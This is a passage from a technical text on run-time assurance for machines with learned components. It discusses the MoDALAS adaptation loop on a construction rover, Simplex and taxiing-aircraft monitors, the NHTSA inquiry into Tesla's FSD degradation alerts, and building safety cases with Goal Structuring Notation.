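It is also unclear when this tactic starts, because the goal model's variables could hold either settings or measurements. Suppose dust arrives while the rover is moving at 0.1 m/s with nothing within 3 meters, as in one of Langford's examples. If the variables hold measurements, the rover already meets G17, so the loop does nothing. The planner may still accelerate to 0.3 m/s, and the loop would react only after the rover had gone too fast. If the variables hold settings, the loop lowers the limits immediately.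 The loop could therefore use the settings to decide when to start the tactic and the measurements to check whether it worked.

### A dust cloud, message by message

In the first scenario, the rover is driving around a construction site to record progress, and the behavior category is 0.

1. A dump truck raises dust as the rover approaches a worker. The object detector and the behavior oracle both receive the dusty images.
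2. The oracle predicts that the detector will be degraded and publishes category 1.
3. A monitor node receives the new category and forwards it to the knowledge node, which stores the rover's state.
4. The change of state triggers the analysis node, which evaluates the goal model again. O1 now holds, but G17 does not.
5. The analysis node selects the cautious tactic and notifies the planning node.
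6. The planning node looks up the tactic's actions and translates them into settings for the path planner.
7. The execution node applies the settings. The minimum distance rises to 1.0 meter, and the maximum speed falls to 0.2 m/s.

When the dust clears, the oracle publishes category 0 and the same nodes run again. The analysis node finds that O1 no longer holds and that the rover meets its goals, and the execution node then restores the previous distance and speed. The scenario includes no waiting period before this change, so in thin dust the rover could switch back and forth between the two settings unless developers add a waiting period or another standard remedy.

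Restoring old values is also risky when one condition turns into another. Suppose the rover stops because the dust is thick enough for category 2, and the dust then thins to category 1. If the loop ends the stop by restoring the speed limit from before the dust, the rover may drive at 0.3 m/s when the limit should be 0.2 m/s, until the cautious tactic takes effect. Developers can avoid this by having the loop calculate the limits from the current category each time instead of saving old values. Both of Langford's scenarios start and end in category 0, so they do not test this case.

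### Stopping for lens flare

In the second scenario, the rover is driving around a parked vehicle when sunlight reflects off the windshield and blinds the cameras. The oracle publishes category 2. The analysis node finds that O2 (a compromised detector) holds and that its resolving goal, G16, does not. It selects the halting tactic, and the execution node sets the maximum speed to zero. When the glare disappears, the oracle publishes category 0 and the rover returns to its original settings.

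Stopping is the right response, but it may make the glare last longer. The reflection depends on the positions of the sun, the windshield and the camera, and once the rover has stopped, only the sun and the clouds are moving. The sun moves only about one degree every four minutes. Moving the rover half a meter might end the glare at once, but the rover shouldn't do that blind. A second tactic could be to call a worker if the glare lasts more than a minute.

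The rover may also start moving again as soon as the category changes. Somebody could have walked up to it while it was stopped, so it should first use its lidar to check that the space around it is clear.

### Waiting for a safe moment to reconfigure

Some changes are dangerous if the rover makes them at the wrong time. Langford's example is halting during a high-speed turn. Tires have a limited grip, which the vehicle uses for both turning and braking. In a turn of radius *r* at speed *v*, the available braking is roughly

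a = √(g² − (v²/r)²)

where *g* here is the greatest acceleration that the tires can provide in any direction. Suppose *g* is 6 m/s² on gravel and a rover takes a turn with a radius of 5 meters at 5 m/s. Turning uses 5 m/s² of grip, which leaves about 3.3 m/s² for braking. If the rover brakes at 5 m/s², it will skid. Once it has slowed to 4 m/s, about 5.1 m/s² is available, so it can brake harder.

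Engineers call a state in which a system can change safely a quiescent state. In MoDALAS, the execution step has to identify such a state before it makes a change. Langford describes three kinds of transition, which Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng, his doctoral advisor, had defined in earlier work:

- In a one-point adaptation, the system changes from the old behavior to the new one in a single step. Lowering a speed limit on a slow rover could work this way.
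- In a guided adaptation, the system first restricts what it is doing until it reaches a quiescent state. For example, a robot might slow down before it switches from cameras to lidar for detecting obstacles.
- In an overlap adaptation, the new behavior starts before the old one ends. A rover could run both obstacle detectors for a few seconds and brake if either one finds something.

Waiting also uses up stopping distance, so the wait needs a time limit. In the turn, the rover does not have to wait, because it can brake gently at first and harder as it slows. The two MoDALAS scenarios require no waiting, because at 0.3 m/s even a turn with a radius of 1 meter uses only 0.09 m/s² of grip.

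Longer transitions create another problem, because the kind of loop Langford describes pauses until a tactic finishes. The pause hardly matters when changing two planner settings, but a switch between sensors might take several seconds. If the detector became compromised during that time, the rover would not respond until the switch was complete. A command to stop should therefore be able to interrupt any other tactic.

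### Adapting from an assurance case

*AC-ROS* (2020), an earlier paper by the group that built MoDALAS, presents a loop that uses an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The group also tested this loop on EvoRally. The top claim in the paper's example is that the rover can patrol its environment. To support this claim, the rover must visit each waypoint within the allotted time, avoid collisions and keep enough power.

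Engineers usually support the claims in an assurance argument with documents such as test reports. AC-ROS instead attaches utility functions where the evidence would go, so the rover can check them while it runs. The power claim, for example, depends on the battery's charge. The argument can also have alternative branches. In the example, one branch covers navigation with all the sensors and another covers navigation with only some of them, so the overall claim can still hold if the rover loses a sensor.

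| | AC-ROS | MoDALAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the loop evaluates | Assurance case | Goal model |
| When analysis runs | When a monitor reports a violation, and at regular intervals | When the rover's state changes |
| Treatment of learned components | No special treatment | A behavior oracle predicts their performance |

MoDALAS also keeps an assurance case but uses it differently, adding the results of evaluating the goal model as evidence alongside tests and proofs from before release. This division of work seems better because a goal model directly defines what the rover must do when its detector is degraded.

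AC-ROS assumes that developers have prepared a tactic for every combination of violated utility functions. With ten functions there are 1,023 combinations, so in practice one tactic has to cover many of them. Langford contrasts AC-ROS with an earlier framework, ENTRUST. ENTRUST evaluates a probabilistic model of the system, while AC-ROS checks measurements directly. Checking measurements avoids errors in a model but cannot predict which of two tactics would work better.

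### How the loop itself can fail

The loop is also software and can fail, and the rover depends on it most when its detector is least reliable. The table lists failures the design could allow, each with a sign engineers could look for in the rover's logs.

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A measurement stays exactly the same while the rover moves | Record the time of every value and treat old values as unknown |
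| Crashed oracle or monitor | Messages stop, and the stored category never changes | Stop the rover if messages arrive too slowly |
| Crashed analysis, planning or execution node | The category changes but the settings do not | Use a separate watchdog that applies the brakes |
| Conflicting tactics | Settings alternate while conditions stay the same | Apply the strictest limit, and test tactics in pairs |
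| No suitable tactic | The rover violates a goal and nothing happens | Make stopping the default |
| Change that leaves the goal unmet | The same tactic runs repeatedly | Set a deadline, then stop and call a person |

A crashed oracle is especially dangerous in MoDALAS because changes of state trigger the analysis. If the oracle crashes in clear air, the stored category stays at 0 even when dust arrives, so the analysis is not triggered and the rover continues at full speed. Running the analysis at regular intervals, as AC-ROS does, would not be enough alone, because it would keep reading the old 0. The loop also has to check the age of the value. The message-rate goals in Anunnaki's model would not detect this failure, because they do not cover the oracle.

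The watchdog should not depend on the path planner. MoDALAS halts the rover by setting the planner's maximum speed to zero, which may have no effect if the planner has crashed. A small separate program could instead send a brake command directly to the motor controller whenever it stops receiving regular signals from the loop. If it waited half a second before braking, the rover would travel another 15 centimeters at 0.3 m/s.

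Tactics can conflict even when each one makes sense on its own. In the AC-ROS example, the rover must reach its waypoints on time. If a tactic for dust slows it down, it may miss a deadline, and a tactic for meeting deadlines might then speed it up again. Priorities determine which tactic runs first, but they don't prevent the second from undoing the first. For limits such as maximum speed, the loop could apply the lowest value set by any active tactic.

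Some goals remain unmet because changing settings cannot satisfy them. Suppose the rover is 0.9 meters from a stack of bricks when dust arrives. The cautious tactic changes the required distance to 1.0 meter, which leaves the rover too close. The planner may be able to steer it clear, but if not, the loop could select the same tactic repeatedly. Stopping would not satisfy G17 either, because its distance limit also applies to a stationary rover. A worker who walked up to the stopped rover would also cause a violation. G17 should require the rover either to keep its distance or to stand still.

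The fail-safe tactic in Anunnaki switches the rover to manual mode, but its postcondition is goal G3, which requires automatic mode. The tactic will therefore appear to fail even when it works. This is harmless if nobody uses the result, and Anunnaki does not use it to set priorities, which are fixed. But if the software adjusted priorities according to success, as MoDALAS permits, it would gradually lower the priority of the tactic that the rover most needs in an emergency. Developers could find such errors before release by running every tactic in a simulator and checking its postcondition.

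### What the demonstration establishes

The MoDALAS demonstration shows that the parts work together in chosen scenarios. The oracle's output reaches the goal model, the loop selects the intended tactic, and the system returns to its old settings afterward. This is a useful result for a system with over 30 nodes, and the design makes each decision easy to trace.

Langford's study does not show that MoDALAS makes a rover safer, because it reports no collision counts, comparison with an unmonitored rover, field error rate or response times. COVID-19 restrictions kept the team from running a full-scale experiment at a construction site. The published examples of dust, rain and glare are effects simulated on a photograph of such a site.

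Research on monitoring human operators faces a similar gap. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* explains that a good forecast of risk does not establish what happens when a system intervenes. It recommends comparing adaptation with fixed automation and with deliberately doing nothing. It also notes that an intervention changes the conditions on which later decisions depend. When the rover slows down, for example, it stays in the dust longer. Crossing a cloud 3 meters wide would take 10 seconds at 0.3 m/s, but 15 seconds at 0.2 m/s.

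A fair test of MoDALAS would therefore include a rover that always drives at the cautious limits. That rover would take 50% longer than one driving at 0.3 m/s, but it would not need an oracle to determine when to slow down. On many sites, this might be a worthwhile trade-off. The test would have to show either that MoDALAS is at least as safe as the slow rover and gets more work done, or that stopping when the detector is compromised prevents collisions that slow driving would not.

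### Work since MoDALAS

Cheng's group has since turned to uncertainty about how other road users behave. Michigan State University's *Modeling and Managing Uncertainty* lists SafeDriveRL (2024), which combines game theory with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and SavviDriver (2025), which tests autonomous vehicles in traffic with many participants. Cheng's profile on the website of MSR, a software engineering conference, also lists EvoDriver (2026), which evolves test suites for autonomous vehicles using novelty search, the method Enlil uses to find varied weather. SavviDriver and EvoDriver are testing tools, so they could help find situations that a goal model leaves out, but neither provides the missing field trial of the loop.

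Run-time adaptation remains an open problem. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and other physical AI systems, lists run-time enforcement and safe fallback as a critical area for future work. It also calls for robots to adapt to the people around them according to the risk, whereas MoDALAS adapts mainly to the state of the rover's own components.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting a monitor determine how much authority a learned controller keeps. Verified behavior would gradually take over as the system approaches the limits of the conditions for which there is good evidence. MoDALAS has a simple version of this in its three categories, but in category 1 the planner still relies on the detector's output and only allows more room for error. A graded design could treat a detection differently from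 an empty list of detections. In light dust, a detected person would still make the rover brake, but if the list were empty, the rover would proceed only if the lidar also showed a clear path.

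## Testing the whole system and learning from failures in service

Engineers have to test the complete machine, and keep collecting evidence after it enters service, to find out whether run-time assurance helps. A monitor, a fallback and a control loop can each pass their own tests without making a rover safer. For example, the oracle might detect most dust clouds but miss the ones that hide people, or the rover might stop as designed but block a truck.

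### What to measure

The most important comparison is between the machine with its monitor and the same machine without it. In a simulator, engineers can run each scenario twice, with the same people, dust and starting position. Suppose they do this for 200 dust clouds and get these results:

| | Safe with the monitor | Collision with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without the monitor | 179 | 1 |
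| Collision without the monitor | 16 | 4 |

The monitor reduces collisions from 20 to 5. Comparing the runs in pairs shows that it prevents 16 collisions and causes one, perhaps by stopping the rover in front of another vehicle. The totals alone would not reveal the collision it causes. A third set of runs could use a rover that always drives slowly.

Collisions may be too rare to count in realistic tests, so engineers also count the hazards that lead to them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes such a chain of events for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. A controller malfunction or hidden centerline markings might cause the aircraft to move further from the centerline than its limits allow, which is the hazard. The accident occurs if the aircraft then leaves the side of the runway.

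The choice of limit affects the result. Boeing required one of its taxiing networks to keep the aircraft within 1.5 meters of the centerline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). In their analysis of a similar system at NASA, He and Schumann used a limit of 40 feet, or about 12 meters. A tight limit gives engineers more events to count, but a monitor that halted aircraft at 1.5 meters would stop many that were in no danger.

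Paired runs also help identify needless interventions. If the monitor stops the rover and the run without the monitor ends safely, the stop was probably unnecessary. But the safe ending may have been luck, so engineers should repeat the run with small changes, such as moving the worker one step to the left.

Testers should measure response time from when the detector becomes unreliable to when the machine slows down. Measuring from the alarm would leave out the monitor's delay. The slowest responses matter more than the average, because an average of half a second could include a few that take three seconds.

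Finally, engineers need to know how often the monitor and the component fail together. Suppose the detector misses a worker in 5% of dust clouds and the monitor misses 10% of all clouds. If these failures are independent, both fail in 0.5% of clouds. But if the monitor misses half of the clouds in which the detector fails, both fail in 2.5%. Engineers should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate on the cases where the detector failed.

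### Injecting faults

Natural failures can take a long time to appear, so engineers cause some deliberately through fault injection. They might alter the camera image, delete a detection, freeze a component's output, delay its messages or shut down the monitor. They know exactly when the fault began, so they can measure the response time. They can also create a joint failure by hiding a worker from the detector while forcing the oracle to report category 0.

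The main weakness is that injected faults may not resemble real ones. If an engineer deletes every detection for five seconds, a simple consistency check will detect this at once. In real dust, the detector may gradually lose the most distant worker while still detecting trucks. The people who choose the faults have often designed the monitor too, so they are likely to choose faults they have already prepared for. Even the CARLA tests of Synergistic Simplex simulated only a network that misses an object completely and continuously.

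Engineers can reduce this problem by searching for failures that the component produces by itself. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign*, a team from Berkeley tested Boeing's network, TaxiNet, in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the team at first which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim at known gaps. The scenarios varied the aircraft's starting position, its heading and the time of day. In many of them the aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and had to satisfy

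◇[0,10] □ (distance from centerline ≤ 1.5 m)

Under this formula, the aircraft must come within 1.5 meters of the centerline within ten seconds and stay there until the simulation ends. Runs that violate the formula make good test cases for a monitor because the network produced the errors itself, rather than an engineer inventing them. Their usefulness still depends on how realistic the simulator's images are.

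### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

In their taxiing demonstration on a Boeing platform, Collins Aerospace and its partners injected a fault by using a deliberately defective network. In one test, they trained the network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00. In another, they trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. This fault is fairly realistic, because the network that He and Schumann tested at NASA had the same weakness. But it is only one kind of fault, and the team knew about it in advance.

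Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the network, as Collins Aerospace explains:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Adds up measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When satellite positioning is unavailable or less accurate |
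| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | When the other two are unavailable |

The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 meters after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a meter after ten seconds and 18 meters after a minute. The system therefore uses the vision estimate to reset the satellite estimate, and starts the inertial estimate from the better of the other two.

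These corrections keep the estimates accurate, but the monitors are then not fully independent. If the vision monitor followed the wrong painted line, it could reset the satellite estimate to the wrong place, and the inertial estimate could then start with the same error, so all three would agree. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. This works only if each monitor estimates its own error well, because the selector would otherwise pick an overconfident monitor. A good test of joint failure would make the vision monitor report a wrong position with high confidence just before a reset.

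The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s, pointing 5° away from the centerline and braking at 2 m/s² needs 25 meters to stop and drifts another 2.2 meters sideways in that distance. At 5 m/s it needs about 6 meters and drifts only half a meter. Slowing down can therefore keep the aircraft within its limits without a halt. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

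A fourth monitor checks whether the network's current image resembles its training data. If it does, the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. This check is sensible for the injected fault because afternoon images look different from morning ones. However, it could return control too early if the network was making mistakes on images similar to its training data.

Collins Aerospace shows individual runs with and without the monitors, and in the runs with monitors, they intervene to keep the aircraft safe. It does not report the number of needless stops, so the demonstration supports the safety requirement better than the requirement to minimize stopping on the runway. Measuring the trade-off between safety and needless stops would take many runs with three versions of the system: one without monitors, one that can only halt and one that can also slow down. Some of the runs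 should use a well-trained network, because most halts in those runs would be needless.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software matches them. Testing can therefore concentrate on the assumptions behind the proofs, such as the accuracy of the sensors and the brakes. Collins Aerospace also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network they guard. For taxiing they probably can, because distance from a line is a single number that several instruments can measure, but there is no comparable measurement for finding a person in dust.

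Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers sent digital taxi instructions to the cockpit, and the crew either followed them by hand or let the automatic system do so, while software simulated normal airport activity (Boeing, 2025). Boeing also demonstrated machine-learning taxiing systems in a project with the European aviation regulator (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*).

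### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two Simplex systems on real hardware. Each system runs on one small computer, which a program called a hypervisor divides into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one part, and the monitor and backup controller run in the other, which also controls the motors. A software crash or cyberattack in the neural network's part therefore cannot directly affect the motors.

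The first system balances a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its monitor calculates an instability index

s = xᵀPx

where *x* lists the angles of the rod and the arm and how fast they are changing. The team chose the matrix *P* so that the backup controller should be able to recover from any state in which *s* is below 1. The backup takes over when *s* reaches 1 and, to avoid chatter, returns control only when *s* falls below 0.1.

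In one test, the network began to lose control of the rod after a push. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. To check the limit, the team sampled states on its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered from every sampled state.

Strictly, the monitor should act on a prediction of the next state, to allow for movement between checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left the prediction out because the computer had little spare processing time, their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a machine that could hurt somebody would need the prediction.

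The timing margin is also small. The network's command must arrive within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 took 3.976. At one command every 4 milliseconds, 10,000 commands cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test might well include a late one. The monitor checks for missing commands and can switch to the backup, so a late command is not necessarily dangerous, but it could cause an unnecessary switch.

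The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor about 2 meters wide. Its network receives three distances from a lidar and chooses a turning rate and a speed of up to 1 m/s. The monitor uses the same distances to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. If anything enters the inner zone, the rover stops until a person allows it to continue.

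| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Driving toward a wall at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s | No collision |
| Normal run through a 20-meter course | Reached the end, with no intervention |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | Stop command within 100 milliseconds |
| Network's output doubled | Reached the end, with speed limits near walls but no stop |

The box test is the most convincing because a real obstacle appeared suddenly. At 1 m/s the rover travels 10 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, so the rest of its stopping distance depends mostly on its brakes and tires.

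The doubled output was meant to simulate a cyberattack. It is a fairly mild fault, since the network still steers away from walls and the rover just moves faster. The team does not report the same run with the monitor switched off, so it is unclear whether the rover would have crashed without it. An attack that steered toward the nearest wall would be a harder test.

It would also test the weakest part of the design, the small side zones. Nesti and colleagues kept these zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. They considered this safe partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack raises that limit to 2 m/s, so their argument no longer applies when the monitor matters most.

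Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but the network and the monitor depend on the same lidar. If the lidar failed to detect a glass door, the network would drive toward the door and the monitor would allow it. They recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

The rover's control program met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 measured cycles. If the cycles are independent, this gives about 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would miss the deadline. At ten cycles a second, the program could still miss a deadline every 100 seconds on average.

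### Monitors in flight

A monitor can also achieve a perfect safety record by preventing the machine from doing its job. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026), a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, therefore measures how well a monitored controller complies with safety limits, how often it completes its mission and how much computation the monitor adds. In the tests, a simulated aircraft flies between waypoints in normal and disturbed conditions.

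Tests of the whole system need to measure how often it breaks a safety limit and how often it completes its mission, in both calm and disturbed conditions. Suppose a monitor cuts the share of flights that break a limit from 10% to 1%, but also cuts completed missions from 95% to 60%. That trade-off might be acceptable over a city but not over open sea. A learned controller that had little training in strong wind may also need the monitor much more often there. A monitor that rarely interrupts flights in calm air could then interrupt most of them in a storm.

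Simulation leaves out many problems of real aircraft, such as vibration and delayed sensor data. *Specifying Monitors for autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), a thesis published by the German Aerospace Center, describes monitors for uncrewed aircraft, with experiments that include an autonomous landing on a ship. Schirmer validated his monitoring tools in flight tests and concluded that they protected effectively against errors by learned components.

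### Tesla's warnings to drivers

The most extensive evidence from service comes from the NHTSA investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, or FSD. The current stage, EA26002, opened on March 18, 2026. It covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 vehicles in the previous stage. NHTSA lists one death and one injury.

The fallback in this system is a human driver. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. When glare, fog or dust affects the cameras, a degradation detector is supposed to warn the driver, who then has to understand the warning and act. Suppose a car is moving at 30 m/s toward a stationary vehicle and its driver takes two seconds to respond to the warning. The car travels 60 meters before it begins to brake, then another 64 meters before it stops, assuming it slows at 7 m/s². The warning therefore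 has to come at least 124 meters before the stationary vehicle, or about four seconds before the car would reach it.

Besides the crashes in which any warning came immediately before impact, Tesla's responses revealed others in similar conditions. In each of these, the software missed the degradation or warned the driver too late, and FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the component and its monitor failed together. This is a particular risk when a car relies only on cameras, because the same glare can hide a vehicle and make it harder for the software to detect that its view is degraded.

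In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and added the degradation detector. A fatal crash occurred on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day, seven months after the crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In 2024, Tesla also changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA sent the letter to Tesla on July 2 and asked the company to explain the change. Tesla may have been trying to avoid annoying drivers with frequent alarms, but a driver who is looking elsewhere could easily miss a silent yellow message, even if the system detected the degradation perfectly.

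In the letter, NHTSA asks for most of the measurements that a system-level test should produce. It asks how long the software takes to detect an obscured area once it comes into view, how long after detection the alert comes, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. It also asks what the car does when FSD disengages, and how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Finally, it asks for the detector's correct detections, false alarms and misses.

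Drivers' expectations matter too, because a driver who believes the car can handle fog may not prepare to take over. The letter lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its questions cover whether these statements are accurate and how well drivers understand the system's limits.

The investigation does not establish that there is a defect, and the letter consistently refers to an "alleged defect". Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. By early December there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the case or that Tesla had issued a recall because of it.

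### What nine crashes can show

Tesla estimated only that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, so three is an upper limit on the number it would have prevented, and the other six would probably have happened anyway. The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few crashes. Even if the nine crashes had been chosen at random and the update had certainly helped in three, the true share of crashes in which it would help could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

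These crashes were not randomly chosen, and they do not show how often the detector works, because there is no crash to report if it warned the driver in time. The crash rate per mile is also unknown. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but a fair rate would need the mileage driven in poor visibility.

The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The agency is also analyzing six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA lists no consumer complaints for the case, but this is weak evidence of safety because drivers may not know that the cameras were degraded.

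In its investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. This should make the count more reliable, because otherwise a crash could be left out if the software handed control back one second before impact. A rover's developers should apply the same rule when they count collisions after a switch to manual mode.

### Needless braking and stopped cars

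On the day NHTSA sent its letter, it also closed a separate 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real dangers the software missed. Judging a company only on false braking or only on missed dangers could reward it for making the other worse.

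Stopping can still be dangerous, even though the hazard in that case was low. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes a Model 3 that was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the driver. A similar death had occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, explains that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports on the two crashes. It is therefore unclear whether the cars had stopped as a fallback, because of a fault or for some other reason.

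A system should record why it stopped, what its monitors reported and whether the driver responded, because investigators need this information to identify the right remedy. If a false alarm stopped the car, developers should improve the monitor. If the alarm was correct, they need a better fallback, such as moving to the shoulder while the car's sensors can still detect it.

### Turning failures into tests

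Developers can reuse every recorded failure as a test. They run the sensor data through the new software and measure how long before the impact it would have raised an alarm. Tesla made a similar estimate for the nine crashes. A replay cannot show exactly what would have happened next, because an earlier warning changes what the driver does and what the cameras see. To study this, developers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary the driver's reaction time.

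They should also keep some failures out of development. If they adjust the monitor until it catches all nine crashes, they can no longer use those crashes to test how well it handles new ones. They should also check the new version for false alarms over many hours of ordinary driving, because a monitor that raises an alarm in every frame would catch all nine crashes too. They can first run this check on vehicles in service, recording the alarms without acting on them.

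Developers can learn only from what the machine records. If the rover saves video only when its oracle raises an alarm, every clip will contain either a correct alarm or a false one, and none will show degradation that the oracle missed. Developers who review these clips could conclude that the only problem was too many false alarms. The rover also has to save randomly chosen clips from drives with no alarm, and somebody has to check them for people the detector missed. Saving extra clips whenever the lidar measures an object that the camera missed would help find such cases sooner.

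## Making the safety case

Someone who did not build the rover, such as a site manager, insurer or regulator, has to judge whether it is safe enough to work among people. Test reports alone are little help, because they don't include the reasons why the results should be enough. An assurance case supplies that reasoning, so a reviewer can find the exact step they doubt. Engineers usually call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

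### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws an assurance case as a tree. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, built it into a set of design tools for machines with learned components. The main elements are:

| Element | Purpose | Example for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that is true or false | The rover navigates the site safely |
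| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately from tests before release and checks during operation |
| Context | Limits what the claim covers | One named site, in daylight, at up to 0.3 m/s |
| Assumption | States something the case relies on without proving it | Nobody on the site lies down in the rover's path |
| Evidence | Supports a claim at the bottom of the tree | A report on braking tests |

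In GSN, "goal" means a claim and "solution" means evidence. A GSN goal is something a reviewer has to be persuaded to believe, unlike the goals in a goal model, which describe what the rover must do.

### A case for the rover

The example case for MoDALAS has one branch for work before release and one for operation:

- C1: The rover navigates its environment safely.
  - Strategy: validate the rover before release.
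    - C2: The rover met its requirements before release. The evidence is software tests, model checking and formal proofs.
  - Strategy: check the rover while it operates.
    - C3: The rover continues to meet its requirements as conditions change. The evidence is the result of evaluating the goal model.

Tests before release cannot show that today's dust resembles the dust in the tests. The goal model cannot show that the oracle has chosen the right category, because it takes the category as given. If the oracle reports category 0 in thick dust, every clause can be true while the rover drives toward a worker. The case therefore needs another claim:

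- C4: When dust on this site makes the detector unreliable, the oracle reports it early enough for the rover to stop.

C4 belongs under the operation strategy, but its evidence has to come from tests in real dust, and Langford published no such tests. In GSN, a small diamond marks an unsupported claim, and C4 should have one until somebody runs those tests.

C3 also needs rewording. As written, it is false in every dust cloud, because the rover exceeds its new speed limit until it has slowed down. The developers could instead claim that the rover meets its requirements again within one second, which they can test.

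The reviewer also has to approve the rover before it has driven on the site, when none of the evidence for C3 exists yet. They can judge only the mechanism, by checking whether the utility functions are right, the loop reacts in time and the brakes work. All of this evidence comes from before release, so the two branches are less separate than they appear in the diagram.

### How much credit a monitor earns

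A reviewer will also want to know how much safer the monitor makes the rover. Suppose the detector and the monitor each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act to prevent an accident. Both will fail on the same demand only once in a million demands if their failures are independent, but that figure doesn't hold if they aren't.

This is usually wrong, because the same demands tend to be hard for both. If 1% of demands involve thick dust, and each part fails on 10% of those and on no others, each still fails on 1 in 1,000 overall. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure from multiplying. In general, the probability that both fail is

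p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ is a part's probability of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when both parts have trouble with the same demands, and engineers rarely know its value.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) proves that multiplying is justified in a special case. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

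Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
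3. B's design is either perfect or not, whatever the demand, so knowing that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this one.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

The 1 in 100 is the degree of doubt about whether B's design contains a flaw, not a failure rate. There is a 99% chance that B never fails. If B does have a flaw, the proof assumes the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. The people near the system would then be no safer than with A alone, even though the risk averaged over both possibilities is lower.

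The result also leaves out hardware faults and assumes that the two probabilities are known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and a mistake such as a misunderstood requirement could undermine both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby cover this by adding a probability *C* for causes common to both channels, which gives approximately

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which is also the lowest value recommended for common causes in British civil nuclear systems. The total in the example is then about 1 in 50,000. Improving the channels soon barely lowers the total. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

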